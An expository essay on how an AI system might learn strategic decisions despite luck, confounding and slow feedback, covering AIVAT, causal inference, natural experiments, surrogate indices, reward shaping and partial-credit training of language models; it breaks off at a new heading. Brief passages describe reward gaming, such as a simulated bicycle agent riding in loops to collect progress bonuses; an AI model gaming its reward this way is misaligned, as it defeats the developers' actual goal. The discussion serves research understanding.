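Researchers who test poker programs have a better remedy. They calculate how lucky each player was and correct the score. Without this correction, even a large difference in skill can be hard to detect. In 2015, four professionals played 80,000 hands of no-limit Texas hold'em over seven days against a program called Claudico. They won by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is a compulsory bet that players use as a unit). Professionals consider that a huge margin, but Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) note in *AIVAT* that the result was only on the edge of statistical significance. In their tests under similar rules, the standard deviation was about 13 big blinds per hand, more than 140 times the professionals' average gain per hand. With that much luck, a match would need about 160,000 hands to have an 80% chance of detecting such a margin. Testing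 a later program, Libratus, took four professionals 20 days, according to *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026).

AIVAT starts from the chips a player won or lost in a hand and adds a correction for each piece of luck. Suppose a player has bet everything, and the last card gives her an 80% chance of winning 100 chips and a 20% chance of losing 100, so her position is worth 60 chips on average. The evaluator estimates the value of the position after each possible card, here +100 for a card that wins and −100 for one that loses. The correction is the average of these estimates, weighted by the cards' probabilities, minus the estimate for the card that came. If she loses, the correction is 60 − (−100) = 160, and her corrected result is −100 + 160 = 60. If she wins, the correction is 60 − 100 = −40, and her corrected result is 100 − 40 = 60.

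The estimates don't have to be accurate. If the evaluator had used +50 and −50, the average estimate would be 30, and the corrected results would be 80 after a win and −20 after a loss. These vary more than before but much less than the raw results, and they still average 60. Inaccurate estimates remove less of the luck, but they don't favour either player, because the correction averages zero as long as the evaluator uses the right probabilities for the cards.

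An earlier method corrected for the cards in this way, and Burch and colleagues extended the correction to the player's own random choices. Good poker players bluff unpredictably, and an evaluator with a program's code knows how likely the program was to make each choice. The evaluator also replaces the actual result with an average over all the private cards the program could have held, weighted by how likely each was given the way the program played. This is valid because the opponent couldn't see those cards and would have acted the same way whichever ones the program held.

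In a million hands between two programs, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation by 68%, compared with 39% for the best combination of earlier methods. Because the number of hands required grows with the square of the standard deviation, a 68% reduction means an evaluator needs about a tenth as many. In a toy version of poker with nearly perfect value estimates, the reduction reached 99.8%. Researchers later used this family of methods to evaluate two landmark poker programs, DeepStack and Pluribus. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports that the approach worked even better for DeepStack than in the original tests.

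This calculation is hard to apply to politics because, unlike the cards in a deck, the shocks that might hit a government in four years have no agreed list, let alone known probabilities. If the evaluator uses the wrong probabilities, the corrections no longer average zero. Suppose a recession would reduce support for a government with risky policies by 10 points and for a cautious one by 2. The true chance of a recession is 30%, but the evaluator assumes 10%. On average, the correction then adds 2 points to the risky government's score and only 0.4 to the cautious one's, which biases the evaluation in favor of risky policies.

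The assumption about hidden information is also weaker in politics, because rivals often learn or guess what a party is planning and act on it. An AI adviser would satisfy one of the requirements better than a human, since its developer can calculate how likely it was to give different advice. Companies can also use market prices to remove some luck from their results, but only luck in things that are traded. An oil company's board, for instance, can work out what profits would have been if oil had sold at the price that futures prices had implied.

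### Pooling cases

Luck slows learning but doesn't prevent it if there are enough cases. DeepSeek's run scored 780 attempts in less than two training steps. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* makes the general point that more data and computing can overcome chance error but not systematic error. A human strategist can't live 200 careers, but copies of one AI system could advise thousands of organizations, and its developer could use all of their results in the same training run.

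Organizations already learn from each other's cases to some extent. *A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship* cites research on learning from train accidents, in which railroads concentrated on their own experience when their performance was close to their targets and looked to other companies' experience when it was unsatisfactory. A developer could pool its clients' results all the time, if the clients agreed to share them.

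How much this would help depends on the kind of decision. If each of the world's roughly 190 countries held a competitive national election every four years and the system advised one party in each election, it would collect about 48 results a year. It would take about four years to reach 194 results and about 16 to reach 780. If the system advised both parties in a two-party contest, one would win and the other would lose however good the advice was, so the developer would have to give them different versions and compare the results. Companies make acquisitions and launch products far more often than countries hold elections, so a widely used system might collect hundreds of results a year on those decisions.

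Many of those results would share the same luck. If a thousand companies follow the system's advice in one year, and their results have a pairwise correlation of just 0.1 because they all depend on the same economy, those results provide only about as much information as ten independent ones. Comparing two versions of the system in the same year removes the effect of shocks that affect both equally, but not of shocks that favour one strategy over the other, such as a boom that makes risky expansions look wise.

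Pooling also assumes that a lesson from one place holds in another. *Putting the individual in the context of the organization* notes that what someone learns about being effective under one manager may not work under another, let alone at a different organization. The same warning applies to randomized trials, because their results also depend on where researchers ran them. A system trained on pooled results might therefore learn what works for an average client and misjudge an unusual one.

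The world changes between cases, too. Suppose that each time a new case arrives, the older ones keep only a fraction λ of their weight as evidence. A record of any length is then worth at most

(1 + λ) / (1 − λ)

fresh cases. With λ at 0.8, that is nine, even after centuries of elections. For the record to be worth 194 fresh cases, the older ones can lose only about 1% of their weight each time. For a leader who fights one election every four years, political life would have to stay almost the same for generations. A system that collects 48 results a year could manage even if old cases lost nearly 40% of their weight annually, so pooling helps with change as well as with luck. But wide use of such a system would itself make the world change faster. Once thousands of companies follow the same advice, their competitors will come to expect it, and the results that showed it worked will describe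 a market that no longer exists.

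## Outcomes with other causes

Feedback is confounded when some other factor influences both a decision and its outcome. For example, governments tend to cut spending in a crisis, when growth would be poor anyway, and to spend freely in a boom. A learner that compares the results will see worse growth after spending cuts even if the choice of policy makes no difference, and adding more cases like these will not remove the bias.

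Suppose that crises and booms are equally common, and that growth averages −2% in a crisis and 3% in a boom whatever the government does. In a crisis 80% of governments choose austerity, and in a boom 20% do. Average growth under austerity is then

0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × 3 = −1%

while the average under spending is 2%. Austerity seems to cost three points of growth when it actually costs nothing. Luck adds its own error. If luck moves each result by a standard deviation of 2 points, 100 cases will put the cost at about 3 points with a margin of error of 1.1, and 10,000 cases will put it at 3 points with a margin of 0.1. The larger record only makes the learner more certain of the wrong answer.

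There is a remedy if the record includes the state of the economy. The learner can compare crises with crises and booms with booms, then average the results according to how common each state is. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, gives the general formula, which for average growth under a policy x becomes

Σ (average growth under x in state z) × P(z)

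where the sum runs over the states z. Here both policies come out at 0.5%, and the false difference disappears. But the formula is valid only if z includes every cause that the decision and the outcome share. Ministers also act on private briefings, on what their party will tolerate and on hunches about next year, and the archive may contain none of this. Pearl notes that in a simple case like this one, the data can neither support nor refute the assumption that nothing is missing.

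Companies that recommend songs or videos have the same problem with their logs. Jeunen and London (2023), in *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding*, show that the size of the bias depends on how the original choices were really made, which an analyst cannot work out from the log. Existing diagnostic checks don't reveal the bias either.

### How other causes get in

In the austerity example, the choice of policy depends on the circumstances. A choice can also depend on things that only the decision-maker sees. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, give an example from the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Undiagnosed heart failure can delay the diagnosis of sepsis, and therefore the antibiotics, while also making death more likely. If hospital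 records omit the heart failure, the delay will look more harmful than it was.

Decisions made together are also hard to evaluate separately. A government in trouble may cut spending, raise taxes, replace its finance minister and ask for a foreign loan in the same month. If governments always do all four at once, it is impossible to tell which of them mattered, however many cases there are. Telling them apart requires cases where governments did some of these things without the others, but those governments probably had reasons for doing so that could also have affected the outcome.

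If a price cut fails because a competitor matches it, the competitor's response is part of what the price cut caused, and a learner should count it. But if a company cuts its prices because it knows that a competitor is short of cash, the outcome is confounded, and price cuts will look safer in the record than they would be against a healthy competitor. Pearl makes a related point about a company that wants to know what would happen if it doubled its price. The company can't work this out from its sales data alone, because customers may have responded to earlier price rises under quite different market conditions.

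Forecasts can also change what they forecast. If a central bank predicts a recession and cuts interest rates, the recession may never come. The forecast could have been right about what would have happened without the cut, but a learner that compares forecasts with outcomes will count it as a mistake. A system trained on enough of these cases would learn to ignore good warnings. The reverse happens when a rumour that a bank will fail causes the failure by making customers withdraw their money.

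### A ladder of causal questions

Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, sorts questions about causes into three levels. The lowest is seeing, which covers questions such as whether customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. The next is doing, which covers questions such as what happens if the shop doubles the price. The highest is imagining, which includes questions about a particular past event, such as whether Kennedy would be alive if Oswald had not shot him. Under Pearl's rule, answering a question takes information from its own level or a higher one, so no amount of passive observation alone can settle what an action will do.

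Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) state this formally in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. According to the summary of their theorem in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026), for almost all causal models, observational data do not determine the effects of actions. The austerity example shows why. In a second, hypothetical world, no crises or booms come before the policies, and austerity itself causes a slump 80% of the time, while spending causes one 20% of the time. A list of policies and growth rates from this world would look exactly like one from the first, but here a government should avoid austerity, which makes no difference in the first world.

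The business scholars Csaszar, Lee, Zemsky and Zenger (2026) adapt the ladder to strategy in their introduction to the journal issue that contains the debate between Csaszar, Hullman, Felin and others. They keep prediction and the effects of actions as the two lower levels, and divide what lies above them into two levels.

| Level | Question | Example | What could check the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
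| 1. Predict a trend | What will happen if X continues? | Hiring to meet projected demand | The outcome, or past outcomes kept out of training |
| 2. Estimate the effect of a familiar action | What happens if we do X? | Sending discount coupons | A randomized experiment, or a case where chance decided who got what |
| 3. Extrapolate to an untried action | What would happen if we did Y instead? | Apple designing laptop chips after success with phone chips | Results from similar cases, then a trial |
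| 4. Build a new causal model | What model would make Z possible? | Sam Walton's new geography of shops for Walmart | Tests of its parts, then a launch |

A company that predicts a trend can ignore its causes. If demand is going to rise, the company needs more staff whatever the cause. Deciding whether to send coupons is harder, because many of the customers who use them would have bought anyway. In the essay's example, the delivery company DoorDash sees that coupons and purchases go together and is tempted to send coupons to everyone. Sending them to a random half of its customers would show how much they increase purchases.

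No such experiment exists for an untried action. Apple's success with phone chips was good evidence about phones, but somebody had to judge whether laptops were similar enough. A trial can settle the matter, but running one takes resources. Because a trial is possible, the essay's third level is easier to check than Pearl's, which includes questions about what would have happened in a case that is already over. Nobody can rerun last year's coalition talks to see how the party would have done in opposition. Reinforcement learning can work despite this limit because it needs only the average effect of a choice across cases. DeepSeek's model improved without learning how a particular failed solution would have ended with one step changed.

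New causal models are the hardest to check because, as Csaszar, Lee and their co-authors observe, most of the relevant data don't exist yet and must come from a costly launch. A planner can test parts of the model first, such as whether one warehouse can supply the shops around it at the expected cost. The launch then produces a single result, which partly depends on luck.

The essay rates today's AI as strong at prediction and much weaker at reasoning about causes. In the same issue, McBride (2026), in *Mean Articulation Machines*, argues, much as Felin does, that this weakness is built in, because language models favour the most frequent patterns in their training text. His argument is mostly conceptual and concerns what a model can learn from text. Csaszar, Lee and their co-authors leave open whether AI might perform well at strategy using methods entirely unlike human causal reasoning.

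### Learning from records and learning by acting

Whether confounding prevents a system from learning from strategic outcomes depends on where it gets its data. A system that learns from historical records inherits whatever confounding they contain, but a system that acts and varies its own actions at random avoids this problem. People who say that strategic outcomes are too confounded to learn from tend to overlook this difference.

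Suppose that in the first austerity world a system could set policy by tossing a coin. Half of its austerity cases and half of its spending cases would fall in crises, and the rest in booms. Growth would average 0.5% under both policies, correctly showing no difference between them. The system would not need data on the state of the economy, because a coin toss balances the other causes of growth, including those nobody has thought of.

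*Dynamic Causal Effects Evaluation in A/B Testing with a Reinforcement Learning Framework* (2020) describes experimental and observational data from the same application. In the experiments, treatments followed a rule fixed in advance, so hidden causes could not bias the comparison. In the observational data, staff intervened to balance supply and demand during severe weather or large events, but the records did not include the weather or the events.

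Reinforcement learning usually avoids hidden confounding because the system generates its own attempts. DeepSeek's model drew each word at random, with probabilities that depended only on the problem and the words so far, so no hidden circumstance could affect both the choice of word and the score. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) accordingly places ordinary training on data at Pearl's level of seeing, and bandits, which are simple programs that repeatedly choose among several options and observe the reward, at the level of doing. The options need not be equally likely to avoid confounding, so long as the developer knows the probabilities and every option could be chosen.

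Records become more misleading as strategies get longer. Namkoong and colleagues give an example that is easy to restate as an election. Half of all parties have good private polls and will win, and the rest have bad ones and will lose. Five times in the campaign, each leader chooses between a bold move and a cautious one, and none of these choices affects the result. Leaders with good polls are bold two-thirds of the time, and leaders with bad polls one-third of the time. Among the campaigns that were bold all five times, those with good polls outnumber the others by

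(2/3)⁵ : (1/3)⁵ = 32 : 1

An analyst who cannot see the polls will find that 97% of the consistently bold campaigns won, compared with 3% of the consistently cautious ones. If each campaign had made only one decision, the figures would have been 67% and 33%. Each further decision doubles the misleading odds, and collecting data from more campaigns would not correct them, even with an infinite number.

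Namkoong and colleagues address this by asking how strong the hidden influence would have to be to overturn a conclusion. They measure its strength by Γ, the largest factor by which hidden information can multiply the odds of choosing one option over another. In the election example Γ is 4, because the odds of boldness are 2 to 1 with good polls and 1 to 2 with bad ones. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, a hidden factor affected only the first decision, whether to give antibiotics. The finding that antibiotics helped held up to a Γ of about 5.6, compared with 1.75 under a cruder method. Analysts still have to judge how large Γ could plausibly be. The method also assumes that hidden factors affect only one decision. Namkoong and colleagues consider such estimates almost always unreliable when hidden factors affect every decision, as a party leader's private information probably does.

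Confounding also affects models trained to imitate experts. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Shaking the foundations* with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on the expert's record correctly learns that a prize follows whenever the expert opens a box. When the model has to choose without the expert's knowledge, it picks a box at random. It then predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is 50%, because it treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is.

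If generals attacked only when secret intelligence showed a weak enemy, a model trained on their decisions without that intelligence may predict victory whenever it chooses to attack. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes a similar error in driving, where an imitator whose input includes the dashboard learns to brake when the brake light is already on, because the light and the braking occur together in the records.

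Ortega and colleagues show that the error goes away if the model treats its own action as an intervention. In Pearl's notation,

P(prize in box 1 | do(open box 1)) = P(prize in box 1) = ½

The "do" marks an action the model chose without knowing where the prize was. Such an action can affect what happens later but carries no information about what came before. Applying the correction requires knowing the causal structure, including whether the prize was in place before the choice.

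Even confounded records are useful for training. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) proposes training on records first, so that the model learns the rules of a game or the grammar of a language, which takes a lot of data. A shorter period of training under the conditions in which the model will act can then remove the false inferences it drew from the records. If that order also works for strategy, it could require far fewer real attempts than learning from scratch. But the training could still take a lot of resources, because each real attempt at strategy does.

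A system can also learn how to experiment from records. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network only to copy an expert. In each episode, the expert changed each of five linked variables to see what it affected, then used the results to push a chosen variable as high as possible. The fourth variable never influenced the fifth in the training examples but did in the test, where the network discovered the link through its own experiments and came close to the best possible score. Its choices matched the expert's strategy better than simple rules or correlations. In a harder version with ten variables, it experimented correctly on combinations of variables it had never seen the expert test.

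This weakens the objection that a model trained on text can learn only correlations, since text includes reports of experiments and explanations of why they worked. In the same study, explanations helped systems generalize correctly even from training examples in which two possible causes always occurred together. But in a follow-up experiment, Lampinen and colleagues found that the network had to be able to change the new variables during the test, not just observe them. A strategic model trained this way might therefore be able to identify the experiment that would settle a question but be unable to run it.

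An AI system often can't randomize the decisions whose effects it needs to learn. A company can randomize coupons and a campaign can randomize its messages, but no government will let a system choose between austerity and spending by coin toss. An AI adviser could randomize its advice, but its clients would decide whether to follow it. Those who follow bold advice may already have been in a strong position, so comparing them with those who don't could introduce selection bias. The developer can avoid this by comparing everyone who received one piece of advice with everyone who received the other, whether or not they followed it. If the advice changes what only half of the clients do, the measured difference shrinks by half, and the developer needs four times as many cases to detect it.

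Acting also doesn't shorten delays, make rare events more common or stop rivals from adapting. Rivalry can bias even a randomized comparison. If the system advises a random half of the shops in a town to cut their prices, those shops may do well by taking customers from the other half, and the comparison will overstate how much the shops would gain if all of them cut prices.

### Natural experiments

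Chance sometimes randomizes decisions that nobody could randomize on purpose. Historians have long disagreed about whether killing a leader changes a country's course. A simple comparison of countries whose leader was assassinated with other countries would be badly confounded. Jones and Olken (2007) found in *Hit or Miss?* that 2.4% of national leaders were targets of an assassination attempt in an average year. War raised the chance of an attempt by 2.8 percentage points, and war also changes countries in other ways.

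Jones and Olken therefore compared leaders who died in an attack with leaders who survived one. Whether an attack succeeded often depended on chance. In 1939 bad weather prevented Hitler from flying, so he left a Munich beer hall early to catch a train. A bomb that would probably have killed him went off there 13 minutes later. In 1976 a grenade bounced off Idi Amin's chest and killed several bystanders.

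Jones and Olken searched the archives of three American newspapers for attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004 and found 298. In 251 of these the attacker used the weapon, and 59 leaders died. To check whether chance determined which leaders died, they compared the two groups on eight characteristics in the year before the attempt, including democracy, war, and the leader's age and time in office. Only population differed significantly, and one difference in eight comparisons is unsurprising. Guns killed about 30% of their targets and bombs only 7%, so they also adjusted for the type of weapon.

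Countries were 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy within about a year when an autocrat died than when one escaped. Ten years later, the countries whose autocrats had died were 19 points more likely to be democracies, though by this measure the gap had narrowed considerably after 20 years. The deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect on institutions. Killing the leader seemed to shorten intense wars and worsen smaller conflicts, but this evidence is weaker because it rests on few cases and some results fell short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

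A study like this answers a question on the second level of the ladder, the effect of an event that has happened many times before, using records that seemed hopelessly confounded. The 59 deaths took 130 years of world history to accumulate. The result also applies directly only to leaders whom somebody tried to kill, and autocrats who lose power in other ways may not leave the same legacy.

The outcome of each attack was random, but the decision to attack, which a strategist would want to evaluate, was not. The 13-point difference could arise because deaths help democracy, because narrow escapes lead to crackdowns, or for both reasons. To separate these effects, Jones and Olken had to compare years with attempts to similar years without any, a method they call more speculative because hidden causes can bias it. Most of the difference seemed to come from the deaths, while failed attempts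 seemed to make moves towards democracy slightly less likely. Because about three-quarters of attempts fail, they estimated that the average attempt had approximately no effect on moves towards democracy.

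## When an early signal can stand in for the final outcome

If a system could get an accurate score for a strategic decision within a week, it would hardly matter that the election is four years away. According to premise P3, no such score is good enough to stand in for the final outcome. A party leader who has just joined a coalition has plenty of early signals. She can look at the polls, count her party's ministries or ask experienced colleagues what they think of the deal. These signals are useful for training only if a system that learns to improve them also gets better at winning elections.

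A developer needs a signal that is checkable, meaning that someone can measure it early, cheaply and reliably. The signal must also be valid, meaning that decisions that improve it also improve the final outcome. Even if a signal and an outcome have been correlated for centuries, improving the signal may not cause the outcome to improve.

### Good measurements that mislead

Chess players count material by giving a pawn 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. Anyone can do the sum in seconds, and in an ordinary position the side that is ahead usually wins. In 1956 the 13-year-old Bobby Fischer let Donald Byrne take his queen on move 18, then checkmated him on move 41. A training program that scored each move by the material count would have penalized the best decision of the game, because the count is a bad guide to whether a particular sacrifice works.

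Medicine has a worse example. Patients who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, and in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs that suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. Patients tried the drugs first, and only those in whom a drug suppressed at least 80% of the extra beats went on to receive, at random, either that drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

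The extra beats were easy to measure and predicted death, but they were partly a symptom of a damaged heart. The drugs suppressed the beats without repairing the damage, and they could cause more dangerous rhythms. A system that learned to treat patients from their heart monitor readings would have become very good at suppressing extra beats while killing some of the patients.

Early signals can still be useful despite these two cases. Strong chess programs choose moves using estimates of who is winning, and doctors rely on blood tests every day. Researchers have developed several ways to use an early signal while limiting the harm when it is wrong.

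### Bonuses that cannot change the goal

The oldest approach, called reward shaping, keeps the final score and adds small bonuses for progress. Poorly chosen bonuses reward the wrong behavior. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a system to ride a simulated bicycle to a destination and rewarded it for progress. It learned to ride in a loop and collect the bonus repeatedly.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found which bonuses are safe. The developer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, that expresses how promising it looks. When an action takes the system from s to a new situation s′, the bonus is

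F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number of at most 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The bonus is positive when things start to look better and negative when they start to look worse. Over an episode of H steps the bonuses, discounted like any other reward, add up to

γ^H Φ(s_H) − Φ(s₀)

because each situation's potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and everything between the start and the end cancels. If the developer sets the potential to zero once the episode is over, only −Φ(s₀) is left. That depends on the starting situation and not on anything the system did, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount and the best policy stays the best.

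In the queen sacrifice example, suppose a win is worth 10 points and a draw nothing, and the program also gains a point for each point of material it wins and loses one for each point it gives up. Giving up the queen and then checkmating scores 10 − 9 = 1, while winning a knight and a pawn and then drawing scores 4, so the program learns to prefer the draw. If the extra points instead come from changes in a potential equal to the material balance, with γ at 1 for simplicity, the program still loses 9 points when it sacrifices the queen. But the potential returns to zero when the game ends, which gives back the 9 points in the won game and takes away the 4 in the drawn one. The win is then worth 10 again and the draw nothing. The bicycle's loop also earns no net reward, since it ends where it began.

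Ng and colleagues also showed that this form is necessary unless the developer knows more about how the environment works. Any other kind of added bonus can make a worse policy look best in some environment.

The guarantee covers which policy is best, but not how soon the system finds it. A player who loses 9 points for every queen she gives up will need to see many sacrifices succeed before she tries them willingly. Shaping also still needs the final score, because without it every policy would earn the same total of −Φ(s₀) and training would not favor one over another. A party that used polls as a potential could learn faster between elections, but it would still need election results to correct whatever the polls got wrong.

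### Learning to estimate the outcome

The ideal potential would be the true value of each situation, because then the bonus would expose a mistake at the moment the system made it. A value function is an attempt to learn that number. The simplest way to learn one is to play many episodes to the end and adjust the estimate for every situation along the way towards the result that followed. A faster way uses the next estimate as well:

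V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here r is any reward received on the step, and α sets how far the estimate moves. If a program estimates its chance of winning at 50%, makes a move and then estimates it at 70%, the first estimate was probably too low. With α at 0.1 and γ at 1, the program raises that estimate to 52% without waiting for the game to end.

Training with this formula still requires some real results, however. If the only reward comes at the end and no episode ever ends, a value function that gives every situation a 50% chance satisfies the formula, because V(s′) − V(s) is always zero, and so does one that gives every situation 90%. The formula spreads information about outcomes back to earlier situations, but it can't create that information. OpenAI Five could learn from unfinished matches of Dota 2 because it also collected rewards during play and its other matches kept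 finishing.

Even with plenty of outcomes, value functions tend to be least accurate far from the end of a task, where a strategist would need them most. Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, tested this on language-model agents doing simulated household chores and online shopping. They stopped an agent partway through a task, had it propose several next actions, and finished the task several times from each one to see which was really better. They then compared this ranking with the learned value function's. Near the end of a task, the value function often ranked the better action above the worse one. Far from the end, its accuracy at this fell close to chance, though it could still predict success in general with some accuracy.

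An estimate that a household task is going badly may be right on average but far too coarse to show whether opening the fridge or the cupboard would help more. The value function of a coalition government would have the same weakness. It might correctly rate a government with a large majority above one with a small majority, but not show which ministry the leader should ask for.

Liu and colleagues got better results by training the value function to predict the probability of success directly and crediting each action with the change in that probability. They also gave this credit less weight when the predictions did little better than always guessing the average success rate. Their method raised success rates by up to 4.1 percentage points over the methods they compared it with. This gain is modest, and it came on tasks that an agent can repeat as often as its developer likes.

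### Statistical stand-ins for long-run effects

Economists who study schools or job training also face outcomes that take years, and they have a method with explicit assumptions. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements into one prediction of the long-term outcome. The analyst first takes past cases in which both are known and works out

index(s) = average long-term outcome among cases with early results s

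She then runs a new experiment, waits only for the early results, and compares the average index of the people who got the treatment with the average of those who didn't.

Athey and colleagues applied the method to a job-training experiment at several sites in California whose effects on employment took nine years to observe. Employment rates from the first six quarters would have been enough to estimate the effect on average employment over all nine years. The standard error was also 35% lower than when using the nine-year outcome itself, an improvement that would otherwise have required about 2.4 times as many participants. The index is more precise because it leaves out the effects of chance events between the second year and the ninth.

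The comparison is valid only under three assumptions. Treatment must be assigned at random, or in a way that is as good as random. The link between early and late results must be the same in the new cases as in the old ones. Once the early results are known, whether someone got the treatment must not help predict the long-term outcome, which in practice means that the treatment's whole effect must pass through what the analyst measured. This last assumption failed in CAST, where two patients with equally steady heart rhythms on their monitors had different prospects if only one was taking flecainide.

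Strategic decisions could easily break it as well. Suppose past elections show that each point a party gains in the polls in its first three months is associated with a gain of half a point at the next election. Joining a coalition as a junior partner raises the party's early polling by four points, so the index predicts a gain of two. But voters also blame junior partners for later compromises, which lowers the party's vote by five points regardless of the early gain. The true effect is a loss of three points, so the advice to join was wrong even though the poll was accurate and the historical link was real.

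More early measurements help, because each one may capture another way the decision affects the result. A party could add its members' morale, its rivals' fundraising and its record of getting bills passed. Athey and colleagues give formulas for the bias when an assumption fails and ways to test the assumptions against further outcomes. The tests need some cases that have already finished.

The main advantage of such an index for training is that a developer has to wait for the final outcomes only once. If the link between early and late results is already known from past elections, a thousand updates could each use a three-month signal, or a simulated one that takes seconds. This considerably weakens the argument from calendar delay, but only for decisions with enough history behind them. It also relies on the old link continuing to hold while training pushes a system to exploit it.

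### Partial credit in language models

More recent work rewards language models for partial progress. It began from a problem Barak and Edelman raised, that complete successes on long tasks become so rare that the system has nothing to learn from. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, September 2026) is one of the clearest versions of this approach.

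The method starts from a worked solution to each problem, which the model in training doesn't see. A second model breaks the solution into points, such as a lemma in a proof or an intermediate quantity in a calculation. The training program divides each attempt into segments, and a judge (another language model) counts how many points the attempt has reached by the end of each segment. The reward for a segment is the increase in that count. An attempt that reaches three of ten points and then goes wrong still gets credit for the segments that reached them.

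A model rewarded for points could collect them and never finish. Fu and colleagues prevent this by giving full credit for any point that the model has made unnecessary. If it finds a shortcut to the answer, it receives all ten points, as if it had followed the whole worked solution. The reward has the same form as Ng, Harada and Russell's bonus, except that a failed attempt keeps its partial credit.

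They calculate how much this helps for a problem with n points, each of which the model reaches with probability p once it has reached the points before it. If only the final answer is rewarded, the signal-to-noise ratio of each update shrinks in proportion to p^(n/2). With p at 0.9, going from 10 points to 100 cuts the ratio by a factor of about 115. The number of attempts needed grows with the square of that factor, so training takes about 13,000 times as many attempts. With a reward for each segment, the ratio shrinks at worst in proportion to 1/log n, so the same change at most halves it.

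In one experiment, the researchers generated math problems of increasing length and used several methods to train a small, 1.7-billion-parameter model on each length.

| What earned the reward | Shortest problems | Medium | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Final answer only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Steps that a judge found logically consistent | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
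| Points reached, credited by segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

Partial credit made no useful difference on the short problems, but on the medium ones the model barely learned without it. Results on real contest problems were more mixed. After training with partial credit on a general set of mathematics problems, the model solved 37.9% of problems from one 2025 contest at the first attempt, compared with 35.4% after ordinary training. On another contest it solved 53.5%, compared with 56.0% after ordinary training.

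One test used problems that the starting model had failed to solve in 16 attempts each. In one version, the researchers cut every attempt off at 4,000 tokens, too early for the model to reach an answer, so it learned only from intermediate points. When later given 16,000 tokens, it solved more of these problems than a model trained with 8,000, which had learned to guess early. An early signal alone was therefore enough to improve the final outcome in this setting, although according to P3 it is not enough for strategy.

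But the signal depended on a worked solution supplied by a stronger model. Nobody has a worked solution for a coalition negotiation that is still going on. A developer could use a past success as the reference, such as the steps by which a junior coalition partner became the largest party in parliament. That record would reflect the party's luck as well as its skill, and a plan that worked against one set of rivals may fail against another. Fu and colleagues suggest that their approach might extend to fields where no program can check the answer, since it uses only a reference solution, but they haven't tried it.

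Their mathematics also relies on features of proofs that strategy lacks. A lemma stays proved, so progress can only go up, whereas a party can win over a coalition partner in March and lose it in May. The proof that points don't distort the goal also assumes that some policy reaches the goal practically every time, and no strategy against capable opponents does. Suppose a system earns one point for each of ten intermediate aims. A bold plan wins half the time, earning all ten points, and otherwise earns none. A timid plan always earns eight points but never wins. The bold plan averages five points, so the system would learn the timid one.

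Other researchers get their intermediate points from the task itself. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, trained agents on simulated chores, where the software reports when the agent has picked up an object or heated it. In ordinary training, at least 39% of attempts reached one of these milestones but earned no credit because they failed the task. Once milestones also earned credit, the success rate on the longest chores rose from 53.5% to 92.9%. "Longest" here means only that the shortest solution took eight steps or more.

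The method assumes that after a milestone it no longer matters much how the agent got there. That is true of a task like heating a potato. But a leader who secured the finance ministry by breaking a promise is in a different position from one who got it by keeping her word, even though the list of ministers is the same. Some strategic work has dependable milestones, such as a signed contract or a passed bill, and partial credit for reaching them could help a good deal.

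### Judgment as the reward

When no instrument can measure progress, a developer can ask experts to rate a plan or choose the better of two. Experts are expensive, so developers also write rubrics, which list what a good answer should contain, and have a language model mark answers against them. A rubric for a memo on joining a coalition might give three points for working out what the other party will do if the talks fail, and two for stating in advance when to leave the government. A model can mark thousands of memos in an hour.

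This makes strategy immediately checkable, but it is far less certain that it makes the signal valid. The logic judge in the table above marked whether each step made sense, and on the short problems it did less than half as well as simply checking the answer. A model can take sound steps without getting closer to a solution, and a strategy memo can be reasonable in every paragraph and still recommend the wrong thing.

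Breadth is also easy to mark. Csaszar, Lee and their co-authors describe an experiment by Kanis and colleagues in which people analysed strategic problems with or without a language model. Those with the model considered more aspects of the problem, but in less depth, and showed no better foresight. Their analyses would have scored higher on a rubric that gave a point for every relevant consideration.

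A judge is more trustworthy if someone has checked its scores against real results. Fu and colleagues did this for the judge model that counted points. They had the model in training continue from different places in a worked solution, recorded how often it succeeded from each, and chose instructions for the judge that made its scores rise with those success rates. The rank correlation between the two was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for a standard rubric. A developer could similarly test a panel of political experts on past decisions. It takes about 194 cases to distinguish a panel that picks the more successful of two strategies 60% of the time from one that guesses, the same number as for a strategist. But the developer can take these cases from archives and needs them only to check the panel, which can then score millions of attempts. The cases would have to be obscure enough that the experts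 don't remember how they ended.

### An overseer who looks ahead

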